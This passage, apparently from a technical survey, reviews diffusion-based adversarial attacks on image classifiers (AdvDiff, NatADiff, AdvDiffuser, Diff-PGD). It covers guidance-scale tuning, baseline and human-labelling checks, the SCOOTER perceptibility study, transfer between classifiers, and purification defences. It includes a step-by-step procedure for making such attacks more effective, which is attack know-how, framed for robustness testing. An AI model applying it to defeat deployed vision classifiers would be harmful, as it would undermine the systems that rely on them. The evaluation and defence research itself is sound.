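| 200 | 96% | 319.0 | 96% | 319.4 | 86% | 281.3 |

Doubling the guidance scale $s$ from 100 to 200 fooled Inception-v3 on one more image out of 50 but worsened FID by 50 points. Attacks on ViT-H needed $s = 200$ to reach the success rate that attacks on ResNet-50 reached at $s = 100$.

The gradient probably didn't cause some of these successes. At $s = 20$, ViT-H misclassified 30% of the images made to fool it, but eight other classifiers misclassified an average of 28.5% of the same images. Most of the errors at this scale probably come from images that are hard to classify anyway, or from the prompt that mixes the two classes. Testing $s = 0$ would have given the baseline error rate without guidance.

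The Inception Score stayed near 4 except for ViT-H, where it fell from 3.9 to 2.9 at the highest scale. Collins and colleagues conclude that stronger guidance mainly reduces variety, and that too much can also make images less like natural ones. This evidence is weak because both FID and the Inception Score are unreliable with only 50 images.

The test also shows how much NatADiff's results depend on retries. Starting at the same scale of 50, the attack fooled ResNet-50 96.9% of the time in the main experiment but only 62% of the time here. For ViT-H at $s = 100$, the figures are 98.5% and 52%. These gaps are far too large to be chance. The main attack makes up to five runs and raises $s$ after each failure, by 15 for ResNet-50 and by 50 for ViT-H. The settings listed for the smaller test include the same retries, but its low success rates suggest it used only one run.

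The published scale is therefore only a starting value. By the fifth run, $s$ reaches 110 for ResNet-50 and 300 for ViT-H. These high scales may partly explain the poor image quality of NatADiff's random-label attacks on ViT-H.

Collins and colleagues also tracked the classifier's gradient during sampling. It fell smoothly to zero as the image neared completion only when guidance was strong enough, because the classifier had then come to favour the wrong label. An attacker can record the gradient's size at each step to see whether a failed run was close to working.

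### Why a scale does not carry over

The published scales range from 0.3 to 500, mainly because they multiply different quantities.

| Attack | Scale | What the scale controls | Steps with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, MNIST | 0.5 | Multiple of $\sigma_t^2$ times the gradient | Probably the last half |
| AdvDiff, ImageNet | 0.7 | Multiple of the gradient; the exact factor is unclear | Probably the last fifth |
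| ScoreAdv | 0.3 | Multiple of $\sigma_t^2$ times the gradient | The last $T^*$ |
| AdvDiffuser, ImageNet | 0.4 | Limit on the change at each step, as a multiple of $\beta_t$ | All, while the classifier is right |
| NatADiff | 50 or 100 | Multiple of a gradient scaled to length 1 | From $t = 700$ |
| AdvDiff's guidance, as tested by Collins and colleagues | 500 | Multiple of a gradient scaled to length 1 | From $t = 200$ |
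| LiDAR attack | 3 to 10 | Distance moved at each step | The last half |

The tenfold difference between the scales of 50 and 500 can come almost entirely from the choice of steps. Both attacks use DDIM, in which each push is about $s\beta_t/2$ times a gradient of length 1. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, $\beta_t$ adds up to 4.94 over the last 700 steps and 0.42 over the last 200. If all the pushes pointed the same way, NatADiff at $s = 50$ would move the latent by about 124 in total, and the other attack at $s = 500$ by about 104. These totals are approximate because Stable Diffusion has a somewhat different schedule and NatADiff repeats some of its steps.

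The right guidance scale depends on the classifier, even when two attacks use the same formula, because one classifier's gradient can be much larger than another's. Normalizing the gradient to length 1 removes this difference in size, but NatADiff still needed a larger scale for ViT-H than for ResNet-50.

The right strength for the classifier's guidance also depends on the diffusion model and the strength of classifier-free guidance. A latent has different units from an image, and a decoder may turn a small change in the latent into a large change in pixels.

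The number of sampling steps affects some attacks more than others. With AdvDiff's DDPM update, using fewer steps makes $\sigma_t^2$ larger at each step, so its sum over all steps stays at about 10. The LiDAR attack moves the latent a fixed distance per step, so halving the number of steps halves the maximum distance the latent can move.

A mistake in the pixel range can also change the effective scale. Many diffusion models use pixels from −1 to 1, while many classifiers take pixels from 0 to 1. If the code computes the gradient in the classifier's range and adds it directly to the diffusion model's image, the guidance is twice as strong as the formula requires.

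### A tuning procedure

Collins and colleagues tuned $s$ by hand, raising it until the attack worked. This finds a usable value but does not show whether a weaker setting or a later start would have done less damage. A robustness test can use a more systematic procedure:

1. Choose 100 to 200 combinations of starting noise, true label and adversarial label, and keep them for every setting. Use a deterministic sampler if possible. With a random one, fix the noise at every step as well.
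2. Generate each image with $s = 0$. Set aside the images that the classifier already gets wrong, and report how many there were. As in the LiDAR attack, the remaining images serve as unguided copies for comparison.
3. Choose which steps to guide. For an ordinary classifier that receives noisy images, the last fifth is a reasonable start. An attack that classifies the denoised estimate can begin earlier. Use one run per image and no shift of the starting noise, so that only $s$ varies.
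4. Double $s$ repeatedly, from a value that changes almost nothing to one that visibly ruins the images. At each value, record the success rate, the LPIPS distance from the unguided copy and the size of the gradient during sampling.
5. Plot success against LPIPS, then repeat steps 3 and 4 with one or two other starting points. The best choice of steps gives the smallest change at a given success rate.
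6. Look at the images at each scale, including those that fooled the classifier. If they have noisy textures, lower $s$ or stop guiding a few steps before the end, so that the denoiser can clean up. If the wrong object appears, start later or strengthen the guidance toward the true class. If the image looks unchanged and the classifier is still right, raise $s$.
7. Test more values between the highest scale that rarely fools the classifier and the lowest that often damages images. If the two ranges overlap, no scale works well for that combination of model and steps, and the attack needs a different design.
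8. Fix the settings and run the attack on new starting noise. Report the success rate after one run separately from the rate after retries, along with the scales that the retries used.

LPIPS is suitable for the sweep because it compares each image with its unguided copy, so a few dozen pairs give a useful average. FID is unsuitable because it needs thousands of images per setting.

Measuring the success rate takes more images. The margin of error on a measured rate of 62% is about 13 percentage points with 50 images and about 7 with 200. Using the same starting noise at every scale makes differences between scales easier to detect, because each image serves as its own control.

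The sweep also gives the smallest scale that fools the classifier for each image. A tester can keep the image made at that scale instead of using one value of $s$ for every image. This limits the damage to images that need little guidance, and the spread of these scales shows how much the difficulty of fooling the classifier varies. If a few pairs of labels need a far higher scale than the rest, the tester should report them separately, because images made at high scales are the most likely to contain artefacts or the wrong object.

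## Checking that an output is a real adversarial example

An attack's success rate is the share of images for which the classifier's prediction differs from the label the attacker requested. This rate alone is weak evidence that the images are adversarial, because the predictions can differ for other reasons. Guidance may have changed what the image shows, so that the classifier is right and the requested label is wrong. Guidance may also have damaged the image so badly that it shows nothing recognisable. Or the image may still match the requested label, but the classifier would have misclassified it even without guidance, because it often fails on this diffusion model's images. In that case the classifier is wrong, but the attack did not cause the error.

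### Measuring the errors that occur without guidance

The tester first makes an unguided copy of every image, with the same true label and the same noise, as in the tuning procedure above. If the attack shifts the starting noise, as AdvDiff does, the copy should start from the original noise so that the attack doesn't affect it. For an attack on a photograph, the tester makes the copy by noising and denoising the photograph in the same way, but without the gradient.

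The classifier's error rate on these copies is the baseline, and it can be high. In the VENOM tests described earlier, ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of the unguided images from Stable Diffusion. The error rate on real photographs can't replace this baseline. In the main results table of Collins and colleagues, ResNet-50 misclassifies only 5.3% of the "clean" images, but these appear to be the photographs that some of the competing attacks alter. Subtracting 5.3 points from NatADiff's success rate would not remove any additional errors that Stable Diffusion's images cause even without guidance.

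The baseline matters less if only the adversarial label $y_a$ counts as a success, because a classifier with 1,000 classes rarely gives an unguided image one particular wrong label. But this stricter rule still counts label flips as successes, because the classifier correctly outputs $y_a$ when the image has turned into an image of $y_a$.

Subtracting the baseline error rate from the error rate with guidance gives the net effect of the attack. Comparing each guided image with its unguided copy also identifies the images that the classifier labelled correctly without guidance and wrongly with it. Only these need to go to human labellers.

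### Labelling the images blind

The labellers should not know which class the attacker requested, which class the classifier predicted, or which images were guided. Including unguided versions of some images shows how often people's labels don't match the requested class even without an attack. No labeller should see both the guided and unguided versions of an image, because the first would suggest a label for the second.

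Few people can name all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so labellers need a short list of answers in random order for each image. The list should contain the requested class, the adversarial class and several similar classes, along with "more than one of these" and "none of these, or unrecognisable". For closely related dog breeds, labellers also need reference photographs or expert knowledge.

Several people should label each image, and the tester should decide in advance how to combine their labels, such as by the majority vote that Song and colleagues used.

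### A worked example with invented counts

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester generates 1,000 images with guidance and 1,000 copies without it.

| Invented result | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified with guidance | 930 |
| Misclassified without guidance | 180 |
| Correct without guidance, misclassified with it | 770 |
| Of these 770: people see the requested class | 539 |
| People see the adversarial class | 139 |
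| People see both classes, or disagree | 54 |
| People cannot recognise anything | 38 |

The attack's success rate is 93%, which is 75 percentage points above the 18% baseline. Guidance made the classifier wrong on 770 images it had labelled correctly and right on 20 it had misclassified, a net change of 750 images.

People confirmed the requested class in 539 of the 770 images. The classifier had labelled 820 images correctly without guidance, so the verified success rate is

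$$\frac{539}{820} \approx 66\%,$$

with a margin of error of about 3 points. The difference between 93% and 66% is large enough to change the ranking of two attacks or two defences.

Suppose people confirmed the requested class in 70% of the 770 guided images and 95% of the unguided copies they saw. Guidance then probably caused most of the failures among the guided images. If labelling all 770 is too expensive, a random sample of 200 would estimate the 70% figure to within about 6 percentage points.

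### AdvDiff's study of flipped digits

Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look for flipped digits in five images of each digit for each attack. The 1,000 judgements per attack therefore cover only 50 images. Participants marked a flipped label in 102 judgements of AdvDiff's images and 425 of the GAN's.

If the participants all agreed, these totals would correspond to about 5 flipped images out of 50 for AdvDiff and 21 out of 50 for the GAN search. With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21% for AdvDiff and from 29% to 56% for the GAN search. These ranges don't overlap, so AdvDiff's advantage is still clear.

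If the 50 images were a fair sample of the successful attacks on the undefended LeNet-5, removing the flips would lower AdvDiff's success rate from 94.2% to roughly 85% and the GAN search's from 88.5% to roughly 51%. This is only an estimate, because the supplement does not explain how Dai and colleagues chose the images or which classifier they attacked.

The participants looked for flips instead of naming each digit, which may have influenced their answers. The study also included no unguided images, so some of the 102 judgements may concern badly formed digits that the diffusion model would have produced even without guidance. The guidance settings for MNIST may have increased the number of flips, since Dai and colleagues chose them for a high success rate and acknowledge that this can harm the images.

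The study cannot provide a flip rate for ImageNet. One extra stroke can turn one digit into another, whereas turning a mushroom into a dog means redrawing most of the picture. AdvDiff also probably guides a smaller share of the steps on ImageNet, so it has less opportunity to change the object. Both differences suggest fewer flips on ImageNet. However, some ImageNet classes differ only in small details, and most people could not tell whether an image from one of these classes had changed class.

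### What the image metrics miss

FID does not use the requested label, so it did not detect the flipped images in NatADiff's test of the mixing weight $\mu$. A few ruined images may also have little effect on the average of a large set.

The Inception Score has the same limitation. In the same test, it improved from 26.1 to 32.0 as $\mu$ rose from 0 to 0.5.

Precision detects many distorted images, but it counts a realistic flipped image as good because the image's features are close to those of real images of the wrong class.

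BRISQUE, which estimates how distorted an image is without a comparison image, also does not take the class into account. In Dai and colleagues' tests, AdvDiff's untargeted version scored 16.2 on BRISQUE and the targeted version scored 18.1 (lower is better), but the targeted version did better on FID, LPIPS and SSIM.

When an attack alters a photograph, LPIPS and SSIM normally compare the result with the original. AdvDiff generates images from noise instead of altering existing ones, so its scores mean little unless readers know which image each output was compared with, and Dai and colleagues do not name it.

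The unguided copy is the best choice for comparison, but the tester also has to state which starting noise produced it. Comparing against a copy made from AdvDiff's shifted noise misses the effect of the shift, which may have changed the whole layout. Even with the right copy, a small change can switch the correct label between two similar breeds, while a large change to the background may leave the true class clear.

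### Recall as a sign of label flips

Recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones, and researchers normally use it to measure the variety of a model's output. Dai and colleagues interpret a rise in recall as a sign of flipped labels. BigGAN's recall rose from 0.21 to 0.35 when they searched its input for adversarial images, while the latent diffusion model's recall rose only from 0.73 to 0.75 with AdvDiff.

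Recall is usually computed over a whole set of images, without using their labels. If one image requested as a burger shows a banana instead, and one requested as a banana shows a burger, the set may contain much the same pictures as before, and recall may not change. Recall can also rise when no image changes class. BigGAN's ordinary images have little variety (their recall is 0.21), and an attack that moves the generator's input to unusual values may add variety within each class.

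Distorted images can raise recall too. The usual calculation draws a neighbourhood around each generated image that reaches one of its nearest generated neighbours. A distorted image far from the others therefore has a large neighbourhood, which may include many real images.

The results for a second GAN, SAGAN, also fit the interpretation poorly. Dai and colleagues associate flipped and low-quality images with falling precision and rising recall, but the search raised both SAGAN's precision (from 0.50 to 0.58) and its recall (from 0.51 to 0.57), while FID worsened.

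Calculating precision separately for each class would be a better test. If the tester compares images requested as burgers only with real burgers, an image of a banana should lower the precision. However, this requires many images per class, and the attack may also mislead the network that supplies the features. Per-class precision could still help a tester decide which classes to have people check first.

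### The design of SCOOTER

An image can keep its true class and still look edited. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) developed a standard way to measure whether people notice the editing. They found that earlier human studies of unrestricted attacks, including AdvDiff's, typically lacked safeguards such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants were needed.

Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example is stricter than that of Song and colleagues. The attacker must start from an image with one correct label, which the classifier gets right. After the attack, people must still assign the same label, the classifier must get it wrong, and the image must look about as real as images from the original source. For the last condition, let $R$ be a person's rating of how real an image looks. The average ratings of attacked images $x'$ and real images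 $x$ must satisfy

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\bigr| \le \Delta.$$

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants online. Each had to pass a colour-blindness test and then pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. In the main part, each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images served as attention checks, and failing two or more disqualified the participant.

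The 346 people who completed the study, 50 to 74 per attack, gave 34,600 ratings. The researchers set $\Delta = 0.2$, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between simulated groups of 50 participants.

They compared the ratings with an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can miss a difference when there are too few data. An attack passes the equivalence test only if the data show that the difference is smaller than 0.2.

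The source images were 2,966 ImageNet photographs, each with one labelled object and no obvious editing. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Salman), which was also one of the targets in AdvDiffuser's tests.

### Ratings of colour-based and diffusion-based attacks

Three of the six attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) gives each region colours that are realistic for that kind of object.

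The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack, from AdvDiff's comparison, optimises a photograph's latent while trying to preserve the image's structure. ACA also optimises the latent, but changes the content more freely. AdvPP, from *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023), combines a distribution that favours the wrong label with a generative model that keeps the result close in meaning to the original.

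The last column of the table gives the share of attacked images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated as modified.

| Attack | Success on the classifier | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
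| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. That alone does not prove that people can see a difference, but even the smallest gap, 1.11, is more than five times the permitted 0.2. Zhang and Wischik describe AdvPP's changes as "difficult for human observers to detect". They were the hardest of the six to detect, but participants still rated the attacked images as clearly less real than the photographs.

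The diffusion-based attacks were generally less noticeable than the colour-based ones, but SemanticAdv, the simplest attack, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack. Fazlija and colleagues report that DiffAttack typically left unnaturally smooth textures and damaged written text, AdvPP deformed backgrounds, and ACA produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. Participants who saw images from AdvPP or ACA trusted the real photographs less and took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 to 19 for the other attacks.

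These ratings do not compare the attacks at equal strength. Participants saw only successful images, and AdvPP had just 241 of them, which may have come from photographs that needed little change. NCF, the most successful attack, was also the most noticeable. The robust target probably required larger changes than an undefended classifier would. Participants also knew they were looking for edited images, and people who are not expecting manipulation would probably notice less.

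### How image metrics and GPT-4o compare with people

Fazlija and colleagues also calculated a version of FID that uses features from a newer network, DINOv2. NCF had the best score, a distance of 147, and AdvPP had the worst, 1,865, even though people found NCF's images the least real and AdvPP's the most. The number of images may explain much of this reversal, since these distances tend to be larger for small sets. NCF had about 2,700 successful images, and the two attacks with the fewest, AdvPP and SemanticAdv, had the largest distances.

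Metrics that compare each attacked image with its original avoid this problem, but they also agreed poorly with people. The researchers tested 15 of them, including LPIPS and SSIM. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a trained quality metric. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and only 0.10 for AdvPP, where 1 is perfect agreement.

GPT-4o received much the same instructions as the participants and rated every image separately. It rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real and detected most of the images from four attacks. But it flagged only 29.5% of AdvPP's images and gave them an average rating of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale. Rating all 2,966 images for one attack with GPT-4o would cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a human study. A tester could use GPT-4o to reject an obvious attack before paying for a human study, but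 a "real" rating from GPT-4o is not good evidence that people won't notice anything. Newer models may do better, though a tester would first have to check them against human ratings.

### What SCOOTER says about step-by-step guidance

SCOOTER did not test AdvDiff, AdvDiffuser or Diff-PGD. Of the attacks it did test, DiffAttack and ACA optimise a latent instead of adding a classifier's gradient after each denoising step. AdvPP may be the only one that adds the gradient this way. Fazlija and colleagues list a "classifier scale of 5.0" among its sampling settings, which suggests step-by-step guidance, but they do not describe how AdvPP applies the gradient. Even if it does use such guidance, AdvPP also adapts its generative model to stay close to the original image, which AdvDiff does not. SCOOTER's results therefore do not show whether people would notice guidance from AdvDiff or AdvDiffuser.

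Like Diff-PGD's survey, SCOOTER asked people whether images looked real, not what the images showed, so it doesn't measure how often an attack changed an image's true label. Its definition also excludes images made from scratch, such as AdvDiff's. Comparing those with photographs would mix visible flaws caused by the diffusion model with flaws caused by the attack.

A tester could adapt the design by replacing the photographs with unguided images from the same diffusion model, so that a gap in the ratings would come from guidance. To measure flips in the same study, the tester could ask participants to choose a class for each image before rating how real it looks.

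## Testing the images on other classifiers and on defences

An adversarial image that fools one classifier can fail against every other. Testers therefore also run the finished images through classifiers with a defence and through classifiers whose gradients the attack did not use. The latter test measures transfer, and the classifier that supplied the gradient is called the surrogate. Checking that each image still shows its original class matters even more in these tests, because an image that has changed class or lost its object will count as a success on almost any classifier.

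### Transfer from ResNet-50

Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images per attack using ResNet-50's gradient and tested them on ResNet-50 and eight other classifiers. Any label other than the requested one counted as a success. With random adversarial labels, their version of AdvDiff's guidance succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 39.0% on average over the nine classifiers. NatADiff averaged 56.8% with random labels and 68.2% with similar ones.

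These averages include ResNet-50 and fall to 31.4%, 51.8% and 64.3% without it. PGD's images fooled the other eight classifiers 7.3% of the time, barely more than the 5.7% error rate on unaltered photographs. ViT-H was the hardest to fool. NatADiff with similar labels succeeded on it 45.3% of the time, compared with 64% to 72% on each of the other seven.

PGD relies on small pockets of misclassified images close to natural ones, and Collins and colleagues point out that these pockets may be in different places for different networks. By contrast, every classifier can detect visible features, such as the snowbank beside the school bus, and classifiers trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same misleading associations.

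Their ablations suggest what helped NatADiff. With random labels, and again averaged over the eight other classifiers, removing the prompt that mixes the two classes lowered the rate from 51.8% to 46.7%, while removing the random image transformations instead lowered it to 42.4%. Even without the transformations, NatADiff beat plain guidance by 11 points, perhaps because it starts guidance much earlier and repeats some of the denoising steps.

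Raising the mixing weight $\mu$ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the transfer rate further, to 65.9%, but some images in this range changed class. Every accurate classifier gives such an image its new label, so these images almost always count as successful transfers. In the survey at $\mu = 0.2$, people did not see the true class in 9% of cases, so images that changed class or became unrecognisable could account for roughly 9 points of NatADiff's transfer rate.

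Damaged images also transfer well, because any classifier may misclassify them. With ViT-H as the surrogate and random labels, NatADiff's images fooled the other eight classifiers 70.0% of the time, but these were the images with visible artefacts. Similar labels also complicate the result, because an image between two breeds of dog is hard for any classifier, even without an attack.

### Errors that the generator causes

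Some of the apparent transfer is probably unrelated to guidance. Collins and colleagues' comparison omits error rates for unguided Stable Diffusion images, but the results for plain guidance suggest that these rates are high. With random labels, images made with plain guidance fooled the eight other classifiers 31.4% of the time when the surrogate was ResNet-50, 34.5% when it was Inception-v3 and 34.2% when it was ViT-H.

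If the guidance itself transferred, images made with ResNet-50 should fool the closely related ResNet-152 more often than images made with a transformer do. But ResNet-50's images fooled it 32.1% of the time, slightly less than the 33.4% for images made with the transformer ViT-H. In the separate VENOM tests, ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of unguided Stable Diffusion images, which is close to both figures. Most of plain guidance's transfer may therefore be errors that the classifiers would have made anyway.

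NatADiff's lead over plain guidance is better evidence of transfer, because both attacks used the same generator. The lead was 20 points with random labels and 25 with similar ones. But the mixed prompt might make images harder to classify even without a gradient. Generating images with that prompt at $s = 0$ would show how much of the lead comes from the prompt.

NatADiff also did best on the classifiers of cat and dog breeds, where the generator seems to cause fewer errors. Its images made with one ResNet-50 and random labels fooled a ResNet-152 30.8% of the time and a vision transformer 27.6%, compared with 17.3% and 19.5% for plain guidance.

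### Three results for the same attack

Published figures for how often AdvDiff's images transfer to another classifier differ by a factor of three. The table gives the share of images made with ResNet-50 that also fooled Inception-v3, as reported by Dai and colleagues, Huang and Tang, and Collins and colleagues.

| Attack | Dai and colleagues | Huang and Tang | Collins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
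| AdvDiff | 14.9% | 47.2% | 35.0% (random label), 42.5% (similar label) |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 42.7% | – | – |
| AdvDiffuser | 20.0% | 43.3% | – |
| DiffAttack | 43.9% | 42.1% | 47.1% |
| AutoAttack | 38.6% | – | 13.3% |
| PGD | – | 30.0% | 11.8% |

Only the figures for DiffAttack roughly agree. Several differences between the tests could explain the rest:

- **Generator.** Dai and colleagues used a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet's classes, Huang and Tang used OpenAI's pixel-space model, and Collins and colleagues used Stable Diffusion with text prompts.
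- **Adversarial label.** Choosing a similar label instead of a random one added 7.5 points in Collins and colleagues' test.
- **Strength.** Collins and colleagues raised the guidance scale after every failed run, whereas AdvDiff's own procedure keeps it fixed. Stronger guidance changes the image more.
- **Baseline.** None of the three comparisons subtracts the errors on unguided images.

The missing baseline, the error rate on unguided images, may account for much of the gap between the first and third columns. Inception-v3 misclassified only 14.9% of the guided images from Dai and colleagues' generator, so its error rate on the unguided ones was probably no higher. If Inception-v3 misclassifies about 28% of unguided Stable Diffusion images, as ResNet-50 did, only about 7 points of the 35.0% come from guidance. Both tests would then show that targeted AdvDiff hardly transfers to Inception-v3.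 Huang and Tang's 47.2% is harder to explain, because it would require an even higher baseline or much stronger guidance, and their version of AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 itself less often than the others did.

In Dai and colleagues' tests, AdvDiff's untargeted variant transferred to other classifiers better than the targeted one. It fooled ResNet-152 52.0% of the time and the transformer ViT-B 36.0% of the time, compared with 20.5% and 17.8% for the targeted variant. They suggest that earlier attacks transfer better than targeted AdvDiff because they follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which nearly all classifiers share. But AdvDiff's gradient of $\log p_f(y_a \mid x)$ is also a cross-entropy gradient, with the wrong label in place of the true one, so the loss alone cannot explain the difference.

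A likelier reason is that the untargeted push continues at full strength after the surrogate misclassifies the image. This moves the image further past the surrogate's decision boundary, and so perhaps past other classifiers' boundaries too. It also changes the image more, with an LPIPS of 0.14 instead of 0.03, so some of the extra successes may come from damage to the image.

The transformer BEiT misclassified 78% to 82% of the images from each of AdvDiff, its untargeted variant, AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack. The other three classifiers misclassified 15% to 52%. BEiT's similar rates across the attacks suggest a cause other than guidance, such as a mistake in preparing the images for BEiT. Running copies of the images generated without guidance through the same code would reveal such a mistake.

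Huang and Tang's own attack, ScoreAdv, transferred only slightly better than AdvDiff when ResNet-50 was the surrogate, with average success rates of 51.2% and 49.7% on nine other classifiers. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the averages were 50.9% and 43.7%, but about 70% of that gap came from two MLP-Mixers, networks that use neither convolution nor attention.

Xue and colleagues made Diff-PGD images with ResNet-50 and tested them on ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and two wide ResNets. Both the altered input $x^n$ and the cleaned image $x_0^n$ fooled these classifiers more often than PGD's images did with the same limit of 16/255. All four classifiers are similar in architecture to ResNet-50, so this is an easier test than transfer to a transformer.

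### Success after purification

Most tests of purification use DiffPure, the defence from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds noise to an input and then removes it before classification. On a ResNet-50 with this defence, Dai and colleagues report success rates of 41.6% for AdvDiff, 75.2% for its untargeted variant and 22.2% for AutoAttack. All three had exceeded 95% without the defence. AdvDiffuser fell to 28.9% and DiffAttack to 30.6%.

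Collins and colleagues obtained comparable rates for AdvDiff's guidance, 35.0% with random labels and 42.4% with similar labels. Huang and Tang again report a much higher rate. With Inception-v3 as the target, DiffPure reduced AdvDiff's success rate only from 91.4% to 71.0%, and ScoreAdv's from 93.4% to 74.7%.

Purification removes the adversarial effects that are specific to the surrogate, ResNet-50, which supplied the gradient. The next table, calculated from Collins and colleagues' results, compares error rates on ResNet-50 with the average over the eight other classifiers.

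| Attack | ResNet-50 | Other eight | ResNet-50 with DiffPure | Other eight with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | 21.9% | 22.4% |
| AdvDiff, random label | 99.6% | 31.4% | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| AdvDiff, similar label | 99.9% | 38.9% | 42.4% | 39.9% |
| NatADiff, random label | 96.9% | 51.8% | 56.3% | 51.6% |
| NatADiff, similar label | 99.3% | 64.3% | 71.3% | 59.2% |

Purification removed almost all the advantage that AdvDiff's random-label attack had gained from ResNet-50's gradient. ResNet-50 then misclassified these images no more often than did classifiers the attack had never used. NatADiff kept some of that advantage, and its success with random labels on the other classifiers hardly changed. Denoising does not remove visible features of the wrong class, label flips or the generator's own errors.

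DiffPure also causes errors itself. PGD's images fooled the other eight classifiers only 7.3% of the time before purification, but three times as often afterwards. Most of AutoAttack's 22.2% in Dai and colleagues' test may therefore be errors caused by DiffPure. The rate rose by more for Natural Color Fool, an attack that recolours photographs, from 30.0% to 56.9% on the other eight. Collins and colleagues suggest that the unusual colours make it harder for the diffusion model to restore the original picture. To measure an attack's own contribution, a tester has to purify the unguided copies as well.

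### Why a change can survive denoising

A denoiser keeps changes that look like ordinary variation between images and removes those that look like noise. The earlier example had a broad feature with a standard deviation of $v = 0.5$ across natural images and a fine pattern with $v = 0.02$. If the defence adds noise up to step $t$ and denoises with a deterministic sampler, the fraction of a change that survives is about

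$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t v^2 + 1 - \bar\alpha_t}}.$$

At Diff-PGD's usual setting, 3 steps out of 50, this gives 92% for the broad feature and 10% for the fine pattern. At 10 steps, it gives 57% and 3%. More noise therefore removes more of the attack, but also more of the picture's real content, which is one reason purification causes errors.

An attack that alternates guidance with denoising has already passed its changes through this filter many times, which gives them some protection against purification. But the protection is limited because the last changes pass through few denoising steps or none. AdvDiff makes its final change after the last denoising step, and if it guides only the last fifth of sampling, much of its effect comes from changes that a purifier can still remove. This fits its steep fall under DiffPure.

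Diff-PGD applies the filter deliberately, since it computes the classifier's loss after noising and denoising the image. On a ResNet-50 with a purifier, Xue and colleagues measured success rates of 0.88 for the altered input $x^n$, 0.72 for the cleaned image $x_0^n$ and 0.35 for PGD. The altered input did better than the cleaned image, probably because the attack had optimised how $x^n$ would look after this kind of denoising.

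The advantage was smaller when the attack had to both survive purification and transfer to another classifier. On four other ResNets with the purifier, the two outputs had success rates of 0.28 to 0.38, compared with 0.17 to 0.26 for PGD.

### Whether the attacker planned for the defence

The comparison between Diff-PGD and PGD is uneven because only Diff-PGD optimised its images against a denoiser. It shows that including the denoiser in the attack works, but not how well PGD would have done if its attack had included the denoiser too. Replacing PGD's target with the complete purified classifier would in effect turn it into Diff-PGD.

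The DiffPure results for AdvDiff and NatADiff have the opposite weakness. The researchers made the images with an undefended classifier's gradient, without accounting for the defence, and purified them afterwards. An attacker who knows about the purifier can differentiate through it, using the memory-saving methods described for Diff-PGD, and average over several random noise patterns. Success rates of 35% or 42% therefore do not measure how well DiffPure would resist such an attacker.

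Collins and colleagues tested a defence that averages ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image. It reduced PGD's success rate from 99.4% to 14.5% and that of AdvDiff's random-label guidance from 99.6% to 35.2%, but NatADiff with random labels still succeeded 85.7% of the time. NatADiff had averaged its gradient over random transformations while generating the images, so they were already partly adapted to this kind of defence.

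Dai and colleagues also tested images made with ResNet-50 against eight defences, including DiffPure. On average, targeted AdvDiff succeeded 36.8% of the time, AutoAttack 30.7% and untargeted AdvDiff 68.9%. AutoAttack slightly outperformed targeted AdvDiff against three of the defences: rounding pixels to fewer brightness levels, resizing and padding the image at random, and a denoising network. If these defences remove AdvDiff's changes as easily as they remove an ordinary perturbation, the two are probably similar in kind.

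AdvDiff fooled adversarially trained networks much more often than small-perturbation attacks did. It succeeded 92.4% of the time on a ResNet-50 trained with PGD, compared with 56.2% for AutoAttack. On a PGD-trained LeNet-5 for MNIST, it succeeded 88.6% of the time, compared with 25.6% for PGD itself. AdvDiffuser was also far more successful than bounded attacks on such networks. Adversarial training with a distance limit offers no protection beyond that limit, and neither attack limits the distance of the finished image. Some of these successes may also be label flips, which are more likely with adversarially trained networks.

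### Adversarial training on generated images

If training against small perturbations does not stop these attacks, a defender can train on the generated images instead. Chen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with AdvDiffuser. They trained one network on attacked versions of real photographs, another on attacked images generated from scratch, and a third on both. They compared these with a network from Engstrom and others trained on $\ell_2$-limited perturbations. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent.

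| Network trained on | No attack | $\ell_\infty \le 8/255$ | $\ell_2 \le 1$ | JPEG | ReColorAdv | LPA | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs | 81.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 39.0 | 35.6 | 1.5 |
| Images from scratch | 61.2 | 22.8 | 25.4 | 17.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 6.8 |
| Both | 67.0 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 35.0 | 30.6 | 2.4 |
| $\ell_2$ perturbations | 90.2 | 33.4 | 38.6 | 6.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

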